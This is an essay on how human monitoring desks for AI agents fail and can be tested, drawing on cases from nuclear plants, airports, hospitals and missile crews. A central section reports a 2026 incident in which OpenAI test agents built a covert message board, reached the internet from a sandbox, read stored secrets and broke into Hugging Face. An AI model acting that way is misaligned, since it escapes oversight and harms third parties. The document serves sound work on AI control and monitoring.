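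The comparison with prisons has limits. Owners are usually honest, want the agents to be safe, and are right about most alerts, so trusting them is far more reasonable than trusting a prisoner who wants to be left alone. Owners also can't take a monitor hostage. But coworkers can still put strong pressure on each other, as when Facebook contractors tried to intimidate quality auditors. A monitor who has often taken an owner's word will also find it awkward to ask for evidence, because asking implies that the owner has become less trustworthy or that the earlier clearances were careless.

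### Rotation

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from organizations that changed many things at once after a scandal, so it can't show which changes worked. Peach Bottom's remedies after the 1987 shutdown ranged from less comfortable chairs to a new shift rotation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The company also replaced many managers, hiring about half of the new ones from outside, and began promoting people for performance rather than seniority.

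A March 1989 NRC memo, filed with Stello's paper, reports that inspectors were generally satisfied but worried that the company was too "tunnel visioned" and might be concentrating on the operators at the expense of other programs. The guards' case shows that fixing one group's habits gives little assurance about another group at the same site, but it doesn't prove the inspectors right, because it came 18 years later under a different owner.

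Rotating monitors between teams should make friendships with agent owners less of a problem, but monitors lose the use of what they know about their old team's agents. If it takes six months to learn what a new team's agents normally do, a monitor who changes teams every two years spends a quarter of their time learning, compared with a tenth for one who changes every five years. In the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy meant to limit its inspectors to five years at one plant. According to a December 1987 memo, several inspectors strongly opposed the policy at a meeting, while a commissioner argued that rotation was healthy for them and for the program, but neither side offered data.

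Moving one person at a time may achieve little, because a lax group pressures newcomers to accept its habits. All ten guards in the videos were on one team, which suggests that a desk should change who works together on each shift instead of moving whole teams between shifts.

### Somewhere else to report

The guard who filmed the videos tried other ways to raise the problem before the videos aired on television. In April 2007, at a children's baseball game, the guard showed them to a maintenance technician. The technician told his supervisor, who said the guard should raise the problem with the security supervisor. But at least two security supervisors who heard about inattentive guards failed to act, and one discouraged people from raising safety concerns.

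The former manager's letter went outside the company, but the NRC sent its claims back to Exelon, including the claim that Exelon's managers knew about the sleeping and weren't dealing with it properly. The agency's guidance is not to refer allegations against a plant's management to the plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the referral also left out useful details, including the claim that guards woke each other for radio checks and the suggestion to monitor the room where they waited. Exelon replied that it couldn't substantiate the claims, and the NRC closed the case in August. The former manager said afterwards that he could have named guards who would have confirmed the story, although he had asked the agency not to contact him.

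The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) concluded that staff should have examined Exelon's answer about its managers more thoroughly. It said that doing so probably would not have exposed the problem, and that ordinary inspections may be unable to detect inattentive guards in closed rooms. An NRC security inspection that began on the day of the referral found no inattentive guards, but nobody had adjusted it to look for them.

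A separate reporting line is therefore useful only if the people who receive the reports can investigate for themselves. On an AI monitoring desk, they should not manage the monitors or the agents, and they should be able to reread a sample of cleared cases instead of asking everyone whether they have been careful. Monitors also have to trust these investigators. Zurich's center had an internal incident reporting system, but some controllers suspected that managers might use it to punish people, and it didn't work as a confidential way to find sources of error.

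### Recording exceptions and asking for relief

A record of exceptions might have made the danger in Zurich visible, though it wouldn't have kept the second controller in the room. One page listing "second controller resting", "radar in backup mode" and "phone lines off" would have shown a supervisor that three reasonable-looking decisions were about to coincide. The center did announce the technical work in written instructions, but neither controller had read them, and they didn't list the warnings that would be lost.

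An AI monitoring desk could log the name and end time for every absence from a seat, every alert a monitor clears because the owner said it was fine, and every check someone switches off. The log has to be quick to fill in, and entries must rarely lead to punishment, or people will go back to unrecorded favors. Managers could also use the log to count things they can't see when arrangements are informal, such as how often one person covers two seats.

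People also need an easy way to ask for relief. The Zurich controller would have had to wake a colleague, and the controller at Reagan airport also put off asking for help. Setting a threshold in advance for calling a second person removes some of the embarrassment, because the monitor is following a rule rather than admitting to struggling. The rule could also call for a second person whenever the alert software is out of service.

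Better working conditions would reduce the need for favors. At Peach Bottom, guards could spend much of a 12-hour shift sitting in the ready room. In April 2007, a plant committee turned down $150,000 for further renovations there. After the videos came out, Exelon put a supervisor in the room around the clock. Filling one such post takes about five people, so this probably cost more within a year than the renovations would have.

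## Second checks and the decision to stop the work

An organization can have a second person check the same cases so that it doesn't rely on one monitor who may be tired, rushed or lenient. The second check helps less the more often both people miss the same problem. When either of them does catch a problem, someone still has to stop the work.

### When two reviewers miss the same problems

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of real problems, and a problem gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 4% of problems get through (20% of 20%). If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. With p for each reviewer's miss rate and ρ for the correlation between their misses, the formula is:

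chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table applies it to the 9 real problems that reach human monitors in the million-run example:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | Problems that get through, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.8 |

Misses are correlated when they have a common cause. Two people who read the same on-screen summary will both miss a problem it leaves out. If they had the same training, they may have learned to dismiss the same types of alert. A reviewer who sees that a trusted colleague has already cleared a case may read it less carefully, or not at all.

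Some problems are also harder to spot than others, so even reviewers who have never met tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer catches every problem in the easy half and misses 40% of those in the hard half, or 20% overall. Both then miss 16% of the hard half, or 8% of all problems, which gives a correlation of 0.25 between their misses. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer removes the effect of trust but not the effect of difficulty. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the raw log instead of a summary, may reduce both effects.

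These figures assume that either reviewer can stop the agent alone. If both have to agree, adding a second reviewer lets more problems through. Two independent reviewers will both catch the same problem only 64% of the time, so 36% of problems get through, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. Letting either one stop the agent means more harmless runs are stopped. If each reviewer wrongly stops 10% of harmless runs, together they stop 19%.

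A second reviewer who sees only the escalated cases reduces unnecessary stops but can't catch a problem that the first reviewer cleared. Someone would have to reread the cleared cases to find it. In the million-run example, those are most of the 1,009 alerts, and rereading them would take up to 336 more hours.

### Flight crews and pairs of nurses

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task, using automated aids that were sometimes wrong. Crews were as likely as individuals to overlook events that the aids failed to report and to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. Training about these errors made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to overlook unreported events. The participants were students, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001)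 found much the same with professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*.

Hospitals have more experience with second checks, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an Australian trial, Kruse and colleagues (1992) counted 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the medicine and 2.12 when two did. The second nurse prevented roughly 29% of errors. That is useful, but far less than one would expect from an independent check by someone equally careful.

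Douglass and colleagues (2018) got a better result in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*. They planted two errors in a simulated emergency and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to use a single or a double check. With a single check, 54% noticed a wrong vial and 9% noticed a wrong dose for the patient's weight. With a double check, 100% noticed the vial and 33% noticed the dose. Both double-check rates are higher than we would expect if the two nurses caught errors independently (about 79% and 17%), though with so few pairs this could be luck. Two-thirds of the pairs that double-checked still missed the dosing error, which took a calculation to find rather than a look at a label.

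The difference most likely comes from how nurses carry out the check on an ordinary day. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double check. Nurses nearly always did the required check, but only about 1% of these checks were fully independent, and in over 90% the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. The required checks were not associated with significantly fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose without having to, perhaps because they did so when they were already paying attention. If an AI monitoring desk shows the first reviewer's verdict above the case, its second check would not be independent either.

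### Whether more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

An extra guard may be working with an attacker. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 10 guards and almost 10% for 100. Guards may also work less hard because they expect others to notice a problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which offsets the extra safety.

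Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose reviewers relax because they know a colleague will look at the same case, and each now misses 35% of problems instead of 20%. If their misses are independent, 12% of problems get through, so two relaxed reviewers still do better than one careful one. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 24% get through, which is worse than with one careful reviewer.

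The opposing tradition goes back at least to Martin Landau (1969), who argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* that an organization can be more reliable than any of its parts if they back each other up. Researchers who study organizations with few accidents found something similar on US aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how many people on the carriers watch the same landings and correct one another's mistakes. The study is observational and doesn't show how safe the ships would be with fewer people watching.

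Sagan's argument doesn't refute this, since he claims only that more guards may reduce security and doesn't measure how often they do. Both sides can agree that the benefit depends on how the organization arranges the checks. At Peach Bottom, for example, some guards covered for one another's naps instead of keeping each other awake.

Some of Sagan's dangers are also easier to avoid on a monitoring desk than at a nuclear site. A second reviewer who can stop an agent, but can't overrule a colleague's decision to stop it, has little power to help an attacker. Picking cases at random for a second check, after the first reviewer has decided, gives that reviewer less reason to relax. The third danger is harder to deal with, because a company that trusts its monitoring desk may let its agents do riskier work.

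### Why a recognized problem may not stop the work

A monitor may understand a problem correctly and still let the work continue, sometimes because nobody is sure who can stop it. The monitor may be able to advise the team that runs an agent but not to halt the agent, while the team assumes the monitor would insist if the problem were serious. Each then takes the other's silence as a sign that the work can continue.

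Stopping the work has a certain cost, while the harm it might prevent is only possible. If stopping costs C and continuing has a probability q of causing harm H, the organization should stop whenever q is greater than C ÷ H. If a day's pause costs $100,000 and the possible harm is $50 million, the threshold is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. At that threshold, 499 out of 500 stops are unnecessary, and each delays a colleague's work. A monitor whose reputation suffers a little each time will stop far less often than the organization should want. A shorter pause is justified at a much lower risk. If an hour's pause costs about $4,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 12,500.

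People also get used to anomalies that end well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to accept damage to seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets because earlier flights had returned safely. But a run of good outcomes can be weak evidence of safety. If an anomaly has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each time, there is still an 82% chance that ten in a row will pass harmlessly.

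When thieves stole card data from Target in 2013, the company's main security center didn't act on an alarm. According to *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley and colleagues, 2014), the first alarms came on November 30, before the thieves had started to move the data out of Target's network, and more followed on December 2. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off, as teams often do when they want a person to make the decision. Target later said that its staff had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up.

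Federal investigators contacted Target on December 12, and the company removed the malware by December 15. The thieves had taken the details of some 40 million cards at the height of the Christmas shopping season. Shutting down the checkouts in those weeks would have been very expensive, but nobody has shown that this influenced the staff. Deleting a suspicious file would have cost very little, so if the staff were weighing costs at all, they probably thought they were deciding whether to investigate, not whether to close the stores.

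### The alert of June 27, 2026

The best-documented decision of this kind about AI agents comes from OpenAI. In the spring and summer of 2026, the company was training and testing models that it didn't intend to release. One of the tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and separately from one another. In July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that people at the company had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

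| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders investigating an outage find that someone has taken over a shared software service | They take the service offline and rebuild it |
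| July 7 | The rebuilt service is working | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | No alert that OpenAI reports | Nothing, while agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | The security tool raises another alert | Responders start to stop the runs five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Investigators find the link to Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |

The on-call staff investigated the alert on June 27 and found that the agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The staff understood what was happening, at least in outline, but advised against stopping it. Two weeks later, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time.

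OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the technical report for containing essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Responders may have expected a hacking test to set off security alerts and assumed this alert was harmless. They may also have believed the activity was still inside OpenAI's own network, or have lacked the authority to do more than advise. All of this is guesswork. June 27 was a Saturday, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that fatigue, a thin weekend roster or a favor to the team running the test played a part.

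The team that saw the message board in May and the responders who found it in June did not include the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. When OpenAI dealt with the outage on July 5 and 6, those leaders did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They therefore treated the problem as a security flaw in one piece of software. They fixed the flaw, which happened to wipe the board, and allowed the tests to restart. The agents had built a new board by July 8.

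Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs. But somebody would then have had to decide when it was safe to restart, and would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) counts the June decision among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

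OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, goes further. It says they "should have", and names weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs as a contributing cause. An agent that reaches the internet from an environment meant to prevent it is a serious finding, even without knowing what happened later. Still, hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, and the responders had presumably seen many alerts that came to nothing, though OpenAI hasn't published how many.

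OpenAI has stopped work in other cases. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, added tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access. The published account is about the model and doesn't explain who decided to pause access or what made that decision easier, which would be useful to know.

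### The employees' earlier warnings

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the break-in. They wrote in emails that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of the article. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes another passage in which the employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

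*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Pusateri acknowledged that OpenAI needs to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

The Times saw the emails, which is good evidence that the warnings and the answer existed. The only evidence that nothing changed afterwards is the employees' word. OpenAI has since reported that the automated monitors reading models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved in the incident, which supports the substance of the employees' warning.

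The emails show that senior people had weighed a visible delay against an uncertain harm and chosen to avoid the delay. Employees who hear of such a choice may reasonably expect the same response to a request to stop a test. The emails don't explain the decision of June 27, however, because they were about monitoring in general and there is no evidence that the on-call staff knew of them or felt the same pressure to meet a release date.

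### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's automated monitors now page security and research staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page. It is writing rules on which kinds of behavior people must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

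The 30-minute rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because a responder no longer has to be convinced of danger to justify a pause. On July 19, an alert came at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In between, starting at around 14:43, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. If the rule had applied and the page had gone out immediately, staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

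It is less clear that the rule would have changed the June 27 decision. Responders had already found the cause of the alert, and someone who can explain an alert may feel entitled to call it false. The rule works only if "false" means that the agent was allowed to do what it did. If responders can call an alert false just because they know which test the activity came from, they could clear the same alert again.

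OpenAI says that its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved at least some of its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors had an easier task than they would have had in July. A page also doesn't stop the work by itself, and on June 27 the work continued after an alert reached the right kind of people.

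### Authority to stop, and rules set in advance

Some workplaces give everyone the right to stop dangerous work. On the aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, even the most junior sailors on deck had a duty to suspend flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking a superior first. Sailors who stopped operations unnecessarily were not punished, and those who were right often received public praise. These practices remove the uncertainty about who may stop the work and much of the personal risk of being wrong.

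Car factories have also made it easy to stop work. At Toyota's plants, workers who notice a problem pull a cord to call a team leader, and the assembly line stops only if they can't fix the problem in time. A Harvard Business School case study of the company's Kentucky plant by Kazuhiro Mishina (1992) reported that a typical worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one pull in a dozen stopped the line. Workers who ask for help that often don't have to decide whether a problem is serious enough to make a fuss about. A monitoring desk could do the same with a button that pauses an agent for ten minutes while a colleague takes a look.

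Neither example measures how much safety the right to stop adds. The strongest numbers come from intensive care. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) covers 103 units, mostly in Michigan, that adopted a short list of hygiene steps for inserting catheters. Staff were to stop any colleague who skipped a step, even a senior doctor, except in emergencies. After 18 months, infections had fallen by about two-thirds. The units also introduced training, new supplies and regular feedback, and the study had no control group, so the drop can't be attributed to the right to stop alone.

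Written triggers can fail if people don't act on them. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman et al., 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to continue as before or to set up an emergency team that staff should call whenever a patient met set criteria, such as a very low blood pressure. Calls nearly tripled, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care did not fall significantly. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. Nurses and doctors often relied on their own judgment, even though the criteria were clear and they had explicit authority to call.

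Committing to a limit in advance seems to help people abandon a failing plan. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) had people in a business exercise decide how much more money to put into a product that was doing badly. Participants invested less if they had set a minimum target beforehand, and also if they knew that others would judge them on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. The second finding matters for monitors because most justified stops will look unnecessary afterwards. A manager reviewing a stop should ask whether the trigger for stopping was met, regardless of whether the agent proved harmless.

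A monitoring desk can rely less on judgment in the most serious cases by letting software apply the trigger. If an agent reaches the internet from an environment that forbids it, the system could pause the run automatically and require a person to restart it. The agent would then stay paused if nobody acted, whereas the agents on June 27 kept running. For triggers that only a person can recognize, the Australian trial suggests counting the cases that met the written criteria and checking in how many of them somebody stopped the work.

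Restarting a stopped test needs its own rule. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering a takeover of one of its own services, and the leaders handling the incident didn't know what other employees had seen in May and June. Someone who doesn't need the test results could approve such restarts, after reading every earlier alert about the same test and asking the people who handled those alerts what they found.

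## Testing the monitors

An organization with good rules for stopping an agent may still not know how often its monitors notice problems. Ordinary records don't show this, so airports, nuclear sites and the military test their staff with planted cases, mock attacks and exams. The scores have often been too high, sometimes because the test was easier than the job and sometimes because someone leaked the answers.

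### Fake weapons in real luggage

The best-documented planted cases are the fake threats added to the X-ray images that baggage screeners check, a technique called threat image projection. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million fake threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software picked each threat from a library of about 1,000 images and placed it at a random position in the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The target rate was 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether the software had planted it. If so, the screener inspected the bag again without the fake image;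 otherwise, staff searched the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that screeners who don't respond in time see a message that they have missed a planted image.

A screener's score is the share of planted images they catch. How far it can be trusted depends on the number of images, because some are much harder than others. Statisticians measure this with reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences and not luck. If a test has reliability r and someone makes it k times as long, the new reliability is:

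new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. Doubling the number of images would raise it to 0.82. Experts recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first half-year of the study and 324 in the last. Most screeners saw fewer than 324 images in that last half-year, so they couldn't have been scored that reliably.

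The requirement grew because average scores rose to around 90%, which left little room for screeners' scores to differ. The screeners may have become better at their jobs, and they may also have got used to the images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of them a year.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching the real item, so the scores identify better screeners. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images, so a screener who scores 90% may catch fewer than 90% of real bombs.

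One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. If screeners caught all of that third and 79% of the rest, they would catch 86% overall.

The scores also leave out false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system didn't separate these rejections from false alarms. A screener could score higher just by flagging more bags. The European Union requires extra training for low scorers, and some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores, so screeners have a reason to flag more. A monitoring desk could prevent this by planting both harmful cases and harmless ones that look suspicious.

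Even a long-running program can have large gaps in its data. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no results from planted images in fiscal year 2013. This was partly because the software that inserts the images wasn't compatible with new X-ray machines and stayed off for an extended period.

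### Whether more planted cases catch more real ones

Airports plant threat images partly to counter the prevalence effect, by making threats seem more common and giving screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Maguire and Dunn's early plan for testing the technology for the FAA included the question of whether this helps screeners catch real threats.

Buser and colleagues' study can't show whether the rate of planted images affects detection in covert tests, because the airport kept the same target rate throughout. A proper test would plant images at different rates for two groups of screeners and then run covert tests on both. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 79% to 85%, it would need about 640 covert tests per group, which in total is more than the study had from four years.

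The laboratory experiments with bursts of frequent targets suggest that the bursts help somewhat but also cause more false alarms. But screeners who learn to recognize fake-looking images may get better only at finding fakes. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it didn't plant anything. They will nearly always be right, so experience won't correct the habit.

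Planting more cases probably makes people more willing to flag things, but the evidence that it helps them catch more real threats is indirect. For a monitoring desk, the better reason to plant cases is to estimate its hit rate.

### 67 failures in 70 attempts

In April and May 2015, testers from the inspector general's office of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to get through airport checkpoints with inoperable handguns and simulated explosives hidden on their bodies. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that 67 of 70 attempts succeeded. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

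The numbers came from unnamed officials. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests* reports that others confirmed them to CNN. The official results remain secret, as the DHS inspector general's office told Congress (DHS OIG, 2015).

With 3 detections in 70 attempts, the 95% confidence range for the detection rate is about 1% to 12%, so bad luck can't explain the poor result. How far the result generalizes is much less clear. The testers knew the screening procedures in detail, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, had described such testers in 2013 as "super terrorists". An ordinary smuggler might do worse. The tests also covered dozens of airports, so each had about three at most, far too few to rank airports or compare shifts. Because the items were on people's bodies, the failures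 involved scanners, software and pat-downs, and are little evidence of how well screeners read X-rays of bags.

In a later round, the department's testers again found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, according to DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017). The public summary gives no failure rate. When Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source whether it was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark," and called this an improvement on 2015 (*TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). Without knowing the number of tests or their difficulty, nobody outside the government can tell whether screening improved or the tests were easier.

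The TSA was also slow to fix what tests revealed. Between 2015 and September 2018, its inspectors submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a new process for fixing them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that the TSA had formally resolved none of them. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

### Tests run by colleagues

The TSA had a group from headquarters and staff at each airport run the same covert tests. The airport staff reported higher detection rates at checkpoints in each of the three six-month periods that GAO examined, and the gap was larger than the TSA's quality standard allowed. The two groups' results for checked baggage were much closer. GAO reported in 2016 that an independent contractor's earlier tests had also indicated that the TSA's covert tests probably overstated screeners' performance.

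GAO's staff watched some of the local tests and saw how screeners could recognize them, and so score higher, without anyone leaking them. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about tests because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams put together their own test items, partly from things they had bought themselves, so some tests were easier than others.

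### The warning of April 28, 2006

In other cases, people did pass on information about a test. In April 2006, the DHS inspector general's testers set out to visit 14 airports. They were at the third, in Jacksonville, Florida, when airline security representatives wrote a warning about them. The TSA's security director in Minneapolis sent the warning to the agency's internal message center under the title "TEST WARNING". The center then sent about 388 TSA employees a version that mentioned boarding passes with altered dates and described a white woman carrying an ID with a photo of an Asian woman.

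A senior official recalled the message after 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already received it, including four at three of the airports still to be tested. Several senior officials, including the TSA's liaison to the testers, knew about the message, but none told the inspector general. The inspector general's office began investigating only in November 2007, at the request of the chairman of a House committee, and reconstructed the events from archived emails. It published its findings in *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (DHS OIG, 2009).

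The TSA denied that the message had compromised the tests. Its chief told Congress that the sender had suspected al-Qaeda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airport tests reveal major security flaws*. DHS OIG found this hard to believe, because nobody had alerted the FBI or even the TSA's own intelligence staff. The results from the first two airports are probably sound because they came before the message, but those from the other 11 are doubtful. The investigators didn't report whether the airports that received the message did any better. If someone had told the testers about the message, they could have changed their methods or sent different people.

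Security staff should usually pass on descriptions of suspicious strangers. Monitors should likewise tell each other about odd sessions, so anyone who tests them with a planted case should expect the whole shift to hear about it.

### Guards who had seen the plan

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On June 26, 2003, its guards defended the site against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would clearly lose two, but they won all four. The result made the site's manager suspicious, and he started an inquiry.

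*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), by the US Department of Energy's inspector general, established that two of the defending guards had seen simulations of all four attacks the day before. They denied that this had affected what they did or told others. An executive at Wackenhut, which employed the guards, said "there was nothing wrong with what occurred", according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. The inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

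They also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, in which the contractor's managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, what they were after and whether there would be a diversion. For one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly had this information three weeks in advance. Others said guards had disabled the sensors that registered when they were "shot", or that managers had swapped in their best people.

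The inspectors found these accounts credible, but no documents confirmed them, and two employees accused of involvement denied it. The earlier scores are therefore unreliable, although they can't be proven false. This matters because the site used such tests to plan its defenses.

The contractor had helped plan the tests that its own guards took, and its fee depended partly on its performance. DOE OIG recommended reconsidering this arrangement. DOE OIG's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examined another leak at Y-12 that year. According to Oak Ridge Today, the guard company's supervisors said they hadn't noticed that a document was headed "Test Key", but the inspector general didn't believe them. This time the leak was discovered before the test, so inspectors could postpone and rewrite it.

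In 2003, the manager became suspicious only because he had a prediction to compare with the result. If the simulations had predicted four wins, the leak might never have come out.

### Missile officers who needed 100%

US Air Force officers who operate nuclear missiles took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders sometimes used the scores to decide promotions, and officers felt they needed 100%. An officer who knows 97% of the answers passes such a test about 99% of the time, but gets three perfect scores in a month only about 6% of the time.

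At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, four officers were at the center of a group that shared test answers in text messages and photos. Investigators discovered this when they searched officers' phones in an unrelated drug case. The cheating dated back to at least November 2011, according to a Defense Department (2014) press briefing. The investigation eventually covered 100 officers at a base with roughly 200 missile officers. Some of the 100 had known about the cheating but not taken part, and the investigation found no good evidence against nine.

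Many people seem to have known about the cheating. In an Air Force survey, 60% of respondents agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew about improper behavior, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. Investigators also found evidence that instructors at the training base had led students to expect help on tests.

Officers across the missile force then had to retake the exam. The Air & Space Forces Association's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reported that 95.6% of the 472 who did passed, about the same share as in earlier years. This suggests that the old pass rates were roughly right, although the suspended officers weren't retested. The old perfect scores are much less reliable, because they may reflect who had received the answers. The Air Force began recording only a pass or a fail and planned to observe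 crews at work more often.

### A test on ordinary shifts

A red-team evaluation that includes human monitors should measure the desk as it normally runs. The testers can write up staged agent sessions as alerts and put them straight into the monitors' queue, so the automated monitor's misses don't affect the result and no agent has to do anything dangerous. About half of the planted alerts should be harmless but suspicious-looking, so that the testers can also calculate a false alarm rate. Someone who knows the desk but doesn't work on it should check that all the planted alerts look ordinary, because monitors will notice reused test material.

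A test should use the desk's own monitors, at their usual hours and with their usual backlog. Hired testers or analysts working through six cases in a quiet room can provide useful data, but they have no queue, no night shift and no colleague waiting for an agent's results. For each planted alert, whoever runs the test should record the time, the length of the queue and how long the monitor had been on duty. They should also record when the monitor opened it, what the monitor decided and whether anyone would have stopped the agent in time.

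Testers also need to find out why monitors missed a case. The TSA asked its testers to record whether each failure happened because the employee lacked knowledge, lacked skill or didn't take a procedure seriously enough. GAO found that some testers picked one of the three by default after ruling out the other two. Observable categories would work better, such as "never opened", "opened too late", "didn't check the log" and "escalated, but nobody acted".

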